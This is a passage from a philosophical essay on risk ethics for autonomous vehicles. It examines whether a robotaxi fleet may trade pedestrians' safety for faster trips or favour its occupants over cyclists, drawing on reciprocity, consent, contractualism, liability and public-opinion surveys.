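Reciprocity also does little to settle how dangerous the roads may become. Fletcher accepts that careless driving might count as reciprocal among people who all drive carelessly. If every manufacturer chose the faster setting, their passengers would endanger one another equally and none would have a complaint, though all would be less safe. Fletcher does suggest that everyone has a right to the maximum security compatible with the same security for everyone else. That would rule out the faster setting, but also the slower one, because everyone would nearly always be safer at a still lower speed. Justifying any speed above walking pace requires a view about what travel is worth, which reciprocity doesn't provide.

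Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, goes further and finds no compelling moral reason to care about nonreciprocity at all. Slavny gives more weight to how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. For Ruth, these considerations usually lead to the same verdict as Fletcher's, since the company could have slowed the car and the passenger got the benefit. But if the car that hit her was delivering her shopping, she was getting some of the benefit too, which seems to weaken her complaint a little even though the risk was just as one-sided.

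### A fair share in the system

Ruth's shopping suggests a broader kind of exchange, in which people accept one risk in return for an unrelated benefit. Hansson works towards this idea by trying out a series of rules:

1. *Somebody may impose a risk if anyone gains more than the risk costs.* This lets one person use another for profit.
2. *The person at risk must gain more than the risk costs her.* Strangers' car journeys do nothing for most of the people they endanger, so this would stop all traffic.
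3. *Alternatively, several people may run the same risk under a system that benefits each of them.* Drivers can now accept danger from one another, but people can't trade different risks. Someone who lives beside one factory and buys the products of another has no way to strike a bargain with someone in the opposite position.
4. *The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.* This permits such bargains. It also permits a society in which a protected upper class gets nearly all the benefits and a lower class does the dangerous work, provided the lower class is slightly better off than it would be outside society.

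Hansson therefore adds fairness. The risk must be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage."

Ruth doesn't drive, so she has no driving to offer in exchange and the third rule doesn't cover her. The fourth probably does, since vans stock the shops she uses, a plumber drives to her house, and an ambulance may one day save her life. It is less clear whether she gets a fair share of the benefits. Someone who walks everywhere faces the danger of traffic without a car body to protect her, and saves no time on journeys. Her position uncomfortably resembles that of Hansson's lower class, even if she is better off than she would be in a world without vehicles.

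Menon and Alexander warn in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that self-driving cars may shift risk between drivers, passengers and pedestrians even while reducing the total, and that people with little economic power are likely to bear more of it.

The main weakness of Hansson's condition is that "system" can mean almost anything. Road transport as a whole easily meets the condition, so a company could defend any setting it liked as part of road transport. But Ruth's food doesn't depend on a robotaxi driving at 55 km/h instead of 50. If the system is just the faster setting, she gets almost nothing from it, and the setting fails the condition.

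A better comparison is with the nearest safer system. Yunmeng Cai, cited in Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025), argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would produce a similar benefit. By this standard, the company cannot use the ambulance to justify the risk it imposes. As with Bhargava and Berkey's duty to choose a safer alternative, much then depends on whether a minute's delay matters. Hansson offers the condition as a preliminary proposal and says that it needs specifying in several respects.

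### What a bystander has agreed to

A robotaxi passenger accepts the company's terms when booking the ride, but Ruth, a pedestrian, has not agreed to anything. Stepping into the street would imply her consent only if she could reasonably stay out of streets, and she can't.

Requiring everyone's actual agreement would again block ordinary activities, because each resident could veto everyone else's car or coal fire. Hansson expects "a society of stalemates". Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson objects that reasonable people differ in how cautious they are about risk, and that nobody has shown they would reach agreement. If we assume they would all apply the same rule for choosing under uncertainty, that rule already determines the answer, so their agreement adds nothing.

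Political consent looks more promising, because a city that votes to admit robotaxis agrees on Ruth's behalf and can change its mind. But the city has agreed to a taxi service, and probably not to a particular trade-off between seconds saved and injuries that it has never seen. Menon and Alexander add that informed consent requires an accurate idea of the risk. They believe that the people most inclined to think AVs safer than human drivers are also likely to bear more of the danger. If so, even an enthusiastic vote would be weak evidence that those at risk knew what they were accepting.

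### Whether insurance makes the exposure fair

If the company can't get Ruth's consent, perhaps it can pay her. Kauppinen's work on crashes gives a reason why somebody should. Kauppinen thinks it is unfair for even careful people who deserve no blame to make an innocent third party bear the consequences of their risky choices.

The timing of compensation makes a large difference. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when debris falls from an airliner. Ten million people, including Jeb, live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hurt, which Endörfer assumes is enough to make up for the injury. Or they could pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance and owe the injured nothing more. Before anyone is hurt, the two schemes are worth the same to each person,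 since a millionth of $500,000 is 50 cents. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that he has already been paid his 50 cents.

The robotaxi company could make the same offer. At $13 million per life, the value used for the 65-second saving, ten expected deaths come to $130 million, or 13 cents a trip. In a region of ten million people, the company could send everyone $13 and say it owed nothing more. Hardly anyone would think this covered what it owed the families of the people killed.

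So the money has to go to the people who are hurt. For a cyclist with a broken wrist, generous no-fault insurance might come close to what Nozick calls full compensation, which leaves the victim no worse off than if nothing had happened. No payment can do this for someone who has died, and deaths are much of what is at stake in a decision about speed.

Even when money can repair an injury, paying for it isn't always enough to make the risk fair. Endörfer imagines people being allowed to point a six-chambered gun with five rounds in it at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger once, provided they pay in full for the damage. This is still clearly wrong, because it treats other people's bodies as something one may use for a fee. A car that passes a cyclist a little too closely is a much less serious case, but the pass still needs a justification other than insurance, and the company owes the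 insurance even when it has one.

### Prospects beforehand and harms afterwards

Contractualists can judge a rule by everyone's prospects beforehand or by how people actually end up, and the fleet case divides these approaches sharply.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging rules by each person's prospects rather than by their results. The main argument, which Rüger (2018) sets out and then attacks in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, uses an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one leg of each child. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. A loving guardian of a single child would choose the riskier vaccine. Frick applies the same reasoning to every child and would give them all the riskier vaccine, even though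 about 1,000 would die, and could tell each one that it was the best choice for that child. T. M. Scanlon, who originally judged rules by their results, later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

Suppose the fleet's billion trips and the danger are spread evenly over the region's ten million people. Each person takes 100 trips, saves a minute on each, and faces a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. The 100 minutes are worth about $33 at $20 an hour, and the risk costs $13 at $13 million a life. Each person gains about $20 overall, so nobody has grounds to reject the faster setting.

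Ruth takes no trips, so she bears the $13 of risk and saves no time. That alone doesn't give her a veto, because banning the faster setting would cost each rider a net $20, more than the $13 she would gain. But people who walk everywhere encounter more cars, so her risk may be higher. If it is ten times the average, it costs her $130, and her complaint is much larger than a typical rider's, though still smaller than that of a commuter who takes 1,000 trips and would lose about $320 from the ban. Whether the fleet may drive faster then seems to depend on who walks the most and who rides the most, which is an odd basis for the decision.

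Rüger's objection is more basic. A villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-strong glass. You must let him shoot either at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, where cracking glass will mildly disfigure the people inside. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists say you should spare that person, since death is far worse than mild disfigurement. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Rüger scores death as 0, disfigurement as 9.5 and full health as 10, so each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Judged by these prospects, you should now let him shoot at the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change the answer, and thinks that judging by prospects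 has let many small harms outweigh a death after all.

Software can hide who bears a risk. Suppose a car's detector recognises wheelchair users late and nobody has checked for this. On the available evidence, every resident seems to face the same tiny risk, but wheelchair users bear most of it. Frick partly addresses this problem with a case in which an expensive test would reveal which children a vaccine won't help. Frick would skip the test, but only because there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to find out. A company that records every trip can check its detector fairly cheaply, so it has a poor excuse for not knowing.

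Frick also admits that prospects can't settle every case. Suppose we can either rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money on cutting 100 other miners' risk of death from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Frick would rescue Jones because no other miner has as strong a claim, even though the safety work would be expected to save two lives. With 1,000 other miners, it would be expected to save 20. Frick concedes that if there are enough other miners, the safety work must take priority over rescuing Jones, for reasons that lie outside contractualism. Fleets of self-driving cars create this sort of case, in which very small individual risks add up to many deaths.

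Endörfer prefers to judge by foreseeable harms, meaning those that at least one person is almost certain to suffer. The fleet's ten expected deaths easily qualify. On this view, the company must use the slower setting, because somebody will otherwise die and cannot be compensated, while riders would lose at most some time under a ban. Endörfer allows an exception where the speed prevents comparable harms. For example, ambulances may ignore traffic rules if they run over one person but save two who would otherwise have died, but they may not do so to deliver medicine for a cold.

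The company can't avoid this by splitting into smaller firms. A firm that runs only 100,000 trips should expect a thousandth of a death, which isn't foreseeable in Endörfer's sense. But Endörfer's test applies to general permissions for a type of conduct, so 10,000 such firms would be in the same position as one large firm.

Fried's objection that such a view would forbid all driving applies to the fleet too. At the earlier baseline of 5 deaths per billion kilometres, a billion 10 km trips at the slower speed would already kill about 50 people. If ten deaths rule out the faster setting, 50 would seem to rule out the slower one. Endörfer accepts that the view is demanding and suggests that perhaps we shouldn't adopt speed rules that are almost certain to take lives. But a ban on driving would impose grave harms of its own, because without motor transport some people would never reach a hospital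 and others would lose their livelihoods. Nobody suffers a comparable harm by arriving a minute late. The view is therefore much more plausible as a limit on risks imposed for convenience than as a reason to forbid driving.

### Programmed in advance

Fletcher's distinction between justifying an act and excusing a person helps explain why a hurried driver seems less blameworthy than an engineer who sets the same margin in an office. A New York cab driver once leapt from his moving cab to escape a gunman, with pedestrians nearby. The risk was unreasonable, but the court excused him because nobody could fairly expect him to stay in his seat. The excuse did not change the rule against abandoning moving cabs. Fletcher also recognises an excuse for unavoidable ignorance, such as that of a man who sounded his horn in fog to warn a tug without knowing that its captain was listening for such a signal.

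An engineer who sets a cost function is not under duress and has plenty of data. The company therefore can't use duress or ignorance as an excuse, and has to show that the risk itself is justified. Menon and Alexander similarly conclude that because people make these decisions at the design stage and not in the middle of a crash, the results should be measurably better than a human driver's, and a self-driving car that is only as good may not be acceptable.

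The contrast between drivers and engineers is easy to exaggerate. Most drivers who put others at risk for convenience do so out of habit. Someone who drives past the same school slightly too fast every morning isn't in an emergency, and has no better excuse than the engineer. The pedestrian faces the same danger in either case. If knowing about a risk made it worse to impose, companies would also have a reason not to measure what their cars do. Fletcher's excuse wouldn't cover a company that chose not to measure, because it applies only to ignorance that a person couldn't have avoided.

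Two differences between human drivers and the company seem to matter. On each of a billion ordinary trips, a driver decides whether to take a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing someone and can do little about the total, while the company makes one decision about ten deaths and can reverse it with a software update. Human drivers also put themselves at risk when they hurry, which gives them some reason to hold back. Menon and Alexander point out that the developers of an AV are not personally exposed to the risks they create.

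### What a convenience trade would have to satisfy

The fleet's faster setting does well or badly depending on which of these conditions one accepts.

| Basis | Condition for a convenience trade | The fleet with ten expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rights with a threshold | The added chance of harm stays below a fixed limit | Passes if we count each trip, fails if we count the fleet |
| Reciprocity (Fletcher) | Outsiders impose similar risks in return, or the company compensates those it injures | May go ahead, but owes compensation to pedestrians even without carelessness |
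| Fair system (Hansson) | The system benefits each person at risk and gives them a fair share | Passes as part of road transport, probably fails for Ruth if judged alone |
| Actual consent | Everyone at risk agrees, knowing the risk | Fails |
| Prospects beforehand (Frick) | Nobody's added risk is a heavier burden than the slower setting would be for somebody else | Passes if the risk is evenly spread, may fail if it falls heavily on a few |
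| Harms afterwards (Endörfer) | No foreseeable death, and full compensation for injuries, unless the speed prevents comparable harms | Fails |

Where a car saves a minute can matter as much as how much risk it adds. On a motorway, nearly everyone a faster car endangers is in another vehicle, and many of them use the same service and save time too. The risk is roughly reciprocal, and Ruth is not exposed to it. On a shopping street, the same minute is saved largely by endangering people on foot, who get little or nothing in return. A company that wanted to be fair in trading safety for convenience would start by doing so only on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. Even there, it would have to answer Endörfer's objection if its fleet were so large that somebody was almost certain to die.

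## Whether a car may protect its occupant at others' expense

Putting pedestrians at risk to save a passenger a minute is hard to justify, because the passenger loses very little by arriving later. It is harder to judge whether a car may put others at risk to protect its occupant, because the occupant could be badly hurt too, and nearly everyone thinks people may do something to protect themselves. For example, a car between a lorry and a cyclist lowers its occupant's risk of injury by moving towards the cyclist.

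A car can favour its occupant to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose the car's planning software multiplies the occupant's risk by a weight, adds up everyone's risks, and picks the position with the lowest total. A weight of 1 counts everyone equally, and higher weights favour the occupant more.

| Weight on the occupant's risk | Position the planner picks | Risk to occupant | Risk to cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
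| 1 | 20 cm towards the lorry | 140 | 100 |
| 2 | Middle of the gap | 80 | 200 |
| 4 | 20 cm towards the cyclist | 40 | 350 |

Giving the occupant slightly more priority makes no difference here, since the car stays on the lorry's side for any weight on the occupant's risk up to about 1.6. The car moves towards the cyclist when the weight is above about 3.7. Raising the weight from 2 to 4 lowers the occupant's risk by 40 units and raises the cyclist's by 150. People who defend occupant priority think the weight may be above 1, and some of their opponents think it should be below 1.

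### What a company owes its customer

Making a car safer for its occupants sometimes endangers other people. It still seems natural for a carmaker to put its customers first, since they trust it with their lives, and nobody objects to airbags, which protect the people inside. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, agrees that companies usually do something good when they make a product safer for its buyer, but points out that most products can become safer without endangering anyone else.

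A company's duty to its customers also has limits. A bodyguard may step in front of a client to protect them, but may not pull a passer-by into the way. If it would be wrong for passengers to protect themselves in a certain way, paying a company to do it for them hardly makes it right. The company's duty to protect its passengers therefore depends on how far they may put their own safety ahead of other people's.

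Many philosophers think people are morally permitted to give their own interests some extra weight. Kauppinen tests this with the case of Sherry, a careful driver whose car goes out of control through a freak failure and heads for Peter, who is sunbathing in a park. Sherry can let the car hit Peter or risk her own life by steering into a ravine. Kauppinen leaves open whether she may let the car carry on, since it may be too much to ask her to give up her life. But if the car were heading for the ravine, it would be wrong for her to steer it towards Peter to save herself.

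In the gap, this might excuse a car for staying in the middle when moving towards the lorry would be better overall, but it would not excuse moving towards the cyclist. The distinction is blurry in ordinary driving, though, because the software is always steering and it is not obvious where the car would be if the software did nothing.

### The Mercedes-Benz remark

In 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver-assistance systems at Mercedes-Benz, appeared to say that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, quote him as saying "Save the one in the car." He reportedly reasoned that if you can be sure only of preventing one death, that is your first priority. According to Katznelson, in *The 21st Century Trolley*, Mercedes-Benz later said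 that the quotation was wrong and that the company had no right to judge what anyone's life was worth.

Because of the correction, the remark is poor evidence of how any Mercedes drives. The correction doesn't show much about that either, since even a company that sincerely refuses to rank lives has to decide how close its cars pass to cyclists.

The reported argument for protecting occupants is that the car can be more certain of saving them. A car does have more information about its occupants than about strangers, since it has sensors in the seats and engineers have crash-tested the cabin. But certainty is only one consideration. Suppose one manoeuvre is sure to save the occupant, and another has a 90 per cent chance of saving two pedestrians. The second saves 1.8 people on average, so someone who cares about the number of deaths would need another reason to choose the first.

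Borenstein and colleagues raise a more practical worry. Carmakers can collect data about passengers more easily than about people outside the car, so if a company may favour whomever it knows most about, it has a reason to keep improving protection for passengers and neglect everyone else. They don't mention the correction to the remark, but their objection applies to any company that reasons this way.

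### Who brought the danger

Kauppinen argues that a car should, by default, put more of an unavoidable risk on its user than on an innocent outsider. The argument relies on the idea of liability. People are liable to a harm when they have lost their right not to suffer it, even if they don't deserve it and aren't to blame.

In one of Kauppinen's cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of Ricky's truck. Ricky can avoid them only by steering into Sven, who is walking along the footpath. Kauppinen thinks that Ricky should not hit Sven, even to save three people, because the students' recklessness created the danger. But if the three are marathon runners whom a misleading sign has sent onto a road open to traffic, Kauppinen thinks the driver should save the larger number, because the runners could not have known they were putting anyone in danger and so have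 kept their rights.

To apply this to self-driving cars, Kauppinen imagines Jerry, whose well-maintained car goes out of control and must either hit Janey, a sunbather, or take Jerry into a ravine. The argument runs as follows:

1. Even a careful user of a self-driving car is at least slightly responsible for choosing to do something that may endanger others, provided that the alternatives were not unreasonably costly.
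2. Someone who is responsible in this way is liable to harm, to some degree, if the danger comes about.
3. So even a careful user is slightly liable.
4. A sunbather in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
5. If either a liable person or a non-liable person must bear a risk, a third party who can direct it must direct it towards the liable one, unless other moral considerations intervene.
6. The programmer is, and should be, a third party.
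7. So the programmer must make the car direct the larger share of the risk towards its user by default.

The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin would reject step 1. They argue that a user whose car crashes has done nothing that other users haven't and is just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can remove blame without removing liability. Even if Jerry is blameless, somebody has to bear the danger, and he chose the ride. Kauppinen also compares users to managers, who share responsibility for what their staff do. This comparison fits an owner who maintains a car better than it fits a passenger who has ordered a robotaxi.

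The proviso about alternatives may excuse some occupants. Kauppinen accepts that a driver taking a heart-attack patient to hospital is probably not liable, because staying at home would have been too great a sacrifice. A blind passenger with no bus service may have a similar excuse for an ordinary trip. The software can't determine which passengers had a reasonable alternative, so a default that treats every occupant as liable will sometimes be unfair.

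It is also unclear whether cyclists count as innocent outsiders. Someone who rides on a narrow, busy road can foresee that cars will have to squeeze past, and could perhaps have gone another way. On Kauppinen's definition, the cyclist might share some responsibility for the tight gap. Kauppinen clears the sunbather of responsibility because lying in a park creates a negligible risk, unlike operating a large machine at speed near unprotected people. The same reasoning would make cyclists much less responsible than motorists, though perhaps not wholly innocent.

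Defenders of the maker's duty to its customer would dispute step 6, since someone with a special duty to Jerry is not a neutral third party. Kauppinen accepts that such duties can matter, and says that people might not have to direct a risk towards their own child. But Kauppinen sees nothing that could entitle users to have their cars programmed to harm an innocent person for their sake. The objection that self-sacrifice is too demanding is also weaker when the choice is made in advance, because someone buying a car accepts only a minute chance of ever being in Sherry's position, facing near-certain death.

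Jerry's liability is slight, so making him bear all the danger seems too harsh. Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's. In everyday driving, a planner could instead divide the danger by changing the car's position. When the car in the worked example is on the lorry's side, the occupant bears 58 per cent of the 240 units of risk that fall on the occupant and the cyclist. The occupant's share is 29 per cent in the middle and 10 per cent on the cyclist's side. To reach Kauppinen's 4/5, the car would have to go even closer to the lorry, which might well hurt more people in total. Kauppinen puts responsibility before reducing total harm, which is plausible for three reckless students but much less so for a passenger who has only ordered a taxi.

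### When safety goes to those who can pay

Berkey puts reducing total harm first. After that, in Berkey's view, companies should program their cars to spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. This principle rules out systematically favoring occupants.

In one of Berkey's cases, a bus with a driver and 30 passengers swerves around an animal on a cliffside road, into the path of a self-driving car. If the car keeps to its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 per cent chance of going over the cliff. On average, about 28 people would die. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its only occupant has a 10 per cent chance of dying and a substantial chance of serious injury, so a car that puts its occupant first would stay in its lane.

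The bus driver has to react in an instant, while the car can draw on large amounts of data to calculate who will get hurt. Berkey therefore expects that cars programmed to favour their occupants would systematically shift danger onto people in human-driven vehicles. Those people would also tend to be poorer, at least while self-driving cars are a luxury. Berkey imagines a case in which people in human-driven cars die five times as often as people in self-driving cars when the two kinds collide, mainly because of how companies programmed the self-driving ones. Berkey thinks this gap would be unacceptable if different programming could spread the danger more equally without causing more deaths.

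Berkey recognises that the argument from wealth depends on prices. If self-driving cars cost no more than ordinary ones, people who kept driving themselves would be choosing to impose extra danger, and users of the safer cars could fairly claim some priority over them. Cheap robotaxis might reverse the pattern, with people who can't afford a car riding in robotaxis and wealthier people driving their own cars.

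Berkey argues that people who choose to ride in cars should bear more of the danger where possible, because pedestrians and cyclists impose little or no danger on them in return. This argument resembles Fletcher's account of nonreciprocal risks and doesn't depend on prices. Berkey thinks it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian, even to protect several occupants from very serious harm.

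Sharing risk fairly among road users need not lead to many more deaths. In simulations reported in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a planner that balanced the risks to all road users reduced total risk the most, though it put its own car at slightly more risk.

### Bull bars and heavy cars

Most trade-offs between occupants' safety and other people's are much less dramatic than the case of a bus on a cliff. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, compare self-driving software to a bull bar, a metal frame that some drivers fit to the front of a car, which protects the car but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Drivers who fit one don't decide to kill anybody, and most will never hit a pedestrian, but across enough cars and years, bull bars cause the deaths of some pedestrians who would otherwise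 have lived.

Software can have the same effect through small adjustments to speed and position. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call such adjustments "statistical trolleys" because they pose no dilemma on any single trip but influence who gets hit over millions of trips. They credit the idea to the bull-bar paper. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, considers a car that keeps further from trucks than from small cars, like the one in Google's patent. Goodall expects truck drivers to have slightly fewer crashes over millions of miles as a result.

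Such a shift would be hard to detect, unlike a bull bar, which is visible from the pavement. Suppose a large fleet is expected to be involved in the deaths of 50 occupants and 50 outsiders a year. An update then slightly changes the cars' position on the road, and the expected figures become 40 and 60. Investigators could examine every crash and find nothing unusual about the gap the car had left. A year's totals might not reveal the change either, because 50 expected deaths can easily turn out to be 43 or 57 by chance. To catch it early, an inspector would have to measure the gaps or look at the planner's weights.

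Buyers have long been able to choose vehicles that protect them but endanger others. In the early 2000s, Jeffrey Runge, then the head of NHTSA, and the safety campaigner Joan Claybrook told US senators that roughly 2,000 deaths a year were caused by crash incompatibility, the danger that arises when vehicles of very different size and weight collide, such as a sport utility vehicle (SUV) and a saloon car. In 2004, the legal philosopher Douglas Husak argued that choosing a vehicle that endangers others in a crash is a moral issue, and asked why people overlook it. Bhargava and Berkey name Husak among the few philosophers who have written about the ethics of driving or selling vehicles.

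SUVs also raise an objection to Berkey's principle. Hardly anyone thinks companies act wrongly by selling large SUVs, which protect wealthier buyers and endanger people in smaller cars. If that is acceptable, software with the same effect should be too. Berkey answers that selling such SUVs is itself troubling, and that safety on the road should not in effect be for sale. People may miss this because they are used to thinking of safer products as harmless to others, and because no single company could change much by refusing to make SUVs. This is a fair reply, but someone who is sure that selling SUVs is acceptable will still conclude that the software is acceptable.

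Later evidence weakens the assumption that protecting occupants must endanger others. In *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reports that in crashes from 2013 to 2016, car drivers died slightly less often in collisions with light SUVs than with other cars of similar weight, although pickup trucks remained a problem. Extra weight also made less difference to the safety of SUV and pickup occupants than it once had. IIHS partly credits designs that manage crash forces better.

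Some of the old danger to others was therefore avoidable, and some of the danger from software may be too. In the lorry example, the car could protect everybody by waiting. A company that wants to justify its car moving towards the cyclist should first have to show that the car could not have protected everybody by accepting a modest delay.

Monfort's *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022* reports death rates for drivers of each type of vehicle and for drivers of the cars those vehicles collided with. Publishing both rates for each self-driving system would show whether it is safe for people in other cars as well as for its own occupants. Pedestrians and cyclists would need separate figures.

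### Asking outsiders to protect themselves

A company can also favour a car's occupants by leaving people outside it exposed to danger. Borenstein and colleagues begin with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. According to the investigators' preliminary report, the software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior," and relied on the human operator to intervene, but the system was not designed to alert the operator. Uber had reasons for its choice, since needless braking can be uncomfortable and can cause a rear-end collision, but Herzberg bore the danger when the operator failed to act.

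Borenstein and colleagues object to how some developers have since talked about pedestrians. They cite the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who told people around self-driving cars, "Please be lawful and please be considerate." The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the cars were supposed to eliminate traffic deaths, and that Ng was now saying they would do so only if people were trained to behave differently. The objection is to making pedestrians primarily responsible for their own safety around a machine that someone else chose to put there, though everyone on the road has some duty to be careful.

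Electronic beacons for cyclists are a harder case, because they might save lives. A car could locate a cyclist who carried one even if its cameras had missed the bicycle. But some cyclists would forget theirs, and visitors from another city might not own one. If engineers came to rely on the beacons, their cars might become more dangerous to anyone without a beacon. Cyclists would also give up some privacy, and possibly money, to solve a problem that the carmaker created. A company that sees a benefit in beacons could pay for them and still design its cars to detect cyclists who don't carry them.

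Borenstein and colleagues mention a possible rule requiring developers to show that their vehicles are safer for people outside them than human-driven vehicles are. Such a rule would stop a company from using its passengers' safety to hide a worse record with pedestrians. It would not settle how much safer people outside the car should be, and a car could comply while still giving its occupant most of the improvement in safety.

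### Whether impartial cars would sell

The most practical defence of occupant priority is that people won't buy self-driving cars without it. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, warn that requiring these cars to minimise deaths might increase deaths, because buyers would keep more dangerous cars for longer.

The strength of this argument depends on how many buyers the rule would deter. Suppose that, over some distance, human drivers would cause 100 deaths, impartial self-driving cars 50, and occupant-first cars 60. If occupant-first cars did half of all driving and humans did the rest, there would be 80 deaths. Impartial cars would achieve the same total with 40 per cent of driving. So in this invented case, the rule increases deaths only if it reduces self-driving cars' share of driving by more than a fifth. If favouring occupants moved deaths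 to outsiders without raising the total, any loss of sales due to the rule would increase deaths.

Berkey accepts that reducing everyone's danger unequally would be better than not reducing it at all, but doubts that companies face this choice. An impartial self-driving car could still be much safer for its occupant than a human-driven one, and companies could explain this to buyers instead of catering to their fears. Buyers would also barely notice everyday settings, so a 20 cm shift in lane position seems unlikely to affect sales unless someone advertised it.

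Competition could still push companies towards favouring their customers. Berkey thinks that each company has a duty not to be the first to sell occupant-first cars, but that others could probably then follow, since customers would otherwise buy from the first company. This concession seems too generous. A company whose cars crowd cyclists can't excuse itself by saying that a competitor's cars would have crowded them anyway. When companies keep their planners' weights secret, each can also believe that another went first. Ideally, Berkey would have the law forbid the sale of occupant-first cars.

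### What people say they want

The evidence that impartial cars would be hard to sell comes mainly from six online studies by Bonnefon and colleagues. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024), participants read about a self-driving car with one or two people inside. Between 1 and 100 pedestrians, depending on the version, suddenly appear in front of it. The car can either stay on course and kill the pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers.

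Participants in studies by Bonnefon and colleagues generally thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers when this saved more people, and their approval grew with the number of pedestrians saved. They still thought so when they imagined themselves or a family member in the car, though much less strongly. But they were far less willing to buy such a car. They wanted other people to have cars that would sacrifice their passengers, preferred to ride in cars that would always protect them, and opposed regulations requiring sacrifice. The researchers called this conflict between what people want as citizens and what they want as buyers a social dilemma.

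Krügel and Uhl tested whether the conflict also arises in ordinary traffic. They showed people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other vehicles and let them move it to any of 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, and moving the car closer to either vehicle made it more likely to hit that one. The researchers varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars, sometimes replaced one car with a cyclist, and told some participants that they were inside the self-driving car.

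People generally moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, and moved it about as far when they imagined themselves as passengers. According to the researchers' regressions, going from equal numbers to five people against one moved the car about 9 positions when it was empty and 8 when participants imagined being inside. As imagined passengers, they were accepting a higher chance of their own death to reduce the expected deaths among others. Confusion is unlikely to explain this, because when 51 participants in a follow-up marked where their own chance of a collision was lowest, they chose the exact middle on average.

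The final sample was 1,807 of the 4,104 people who started. The rest failed at least one of two questions checking that they understood the situation. The researchers describe their sample as representative of Germany, but more than half of those who started were excluded, and people who found the task confusing might have answered differently.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the work to almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. In every country, the large majority took the severity of a collision into account instead of only minimising its likelihood. Krügel and Uhl report that the social dilemma disappeared in all eight countries.

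### Why the conflict disappeared

The most obvious difference is that participants in 2016 had to imagine certain death, whereas those in the German survey accepted a slight increase in a tiny risk. Krügel and Uhl compare this to a burning building, which people are more willing to enter to save a child if they have a chance of surviving.

The German task also let passengers reduce the risk to others while barely raising their own. If the chance of hitting either neighbouring car is one in a million in the middle position, moving slightly away from a car with five people, towards a car with one, might change these chances to 0.91 and 1.10 in a million. The passenger would die in either collision, so the passenger's own risk rises from 2.00 to 2.01 in a million, while expected deaths in the other cars fall from 6.00 to 5.65 in a million. Even a fairly selfish passenger might agree to this,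 since the others gain about 35 times as much as the passenger loses. The passenger's risk is lowest in the middle, so a small move in either direction hardly changes it.

The conflict is much sharper when a car is between a lorry and a cyclist. The car's occupant is safer close to the cyclist, because hitting a bicycle rarely hurts anyone inside a car. The German survey didn't test this conflict, because the self-driving car was always empty when it was next to a cyclist. The results show that people will give up a little safety for others when they lose almost nothing by it, but not whether they would endanger a cyclist to protect themselves.

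The German participants also had to say only where the car should drive, not whether they would buy it. Their task therefore could not have revealed the sharpest contrast from 2016, between what people approved of and what they would buy. The results do show that imagining oneself inside the car no longer changed the moral judgement the way it had in 2016.

### From a survey answer to a purchase or a principle

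Neither kind of survey reliably forecasts sales, because participants face no consequences for where they place a car on a screen or for refusing to buy one that isn't for sale. Krügel notes that most participants in such studies have little experience of self-driving cars, and that their attitudes may change once they have some. Someone buying a ride is likely to think mostly about the price and the wait. Both the 2016 results, which suggest that impartial cars would fail, and the later surveys, which suggest that they would succeed, are therefore weak evidence.

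Krügel argues that the public should have a say in how cars distribute risk, because the public faces that risk. This is a good reason to consult people, but a popular answer can still be wrong. In the Moral Machine experiment, a worldwide online survey that collected almost 40 million judgements about unavoidable crashes, participants strongly preferred sparing the young over the old. German ethics guidelines prohibit any such distinction by age, and few people would want an engineer to override that rule because of a poll.

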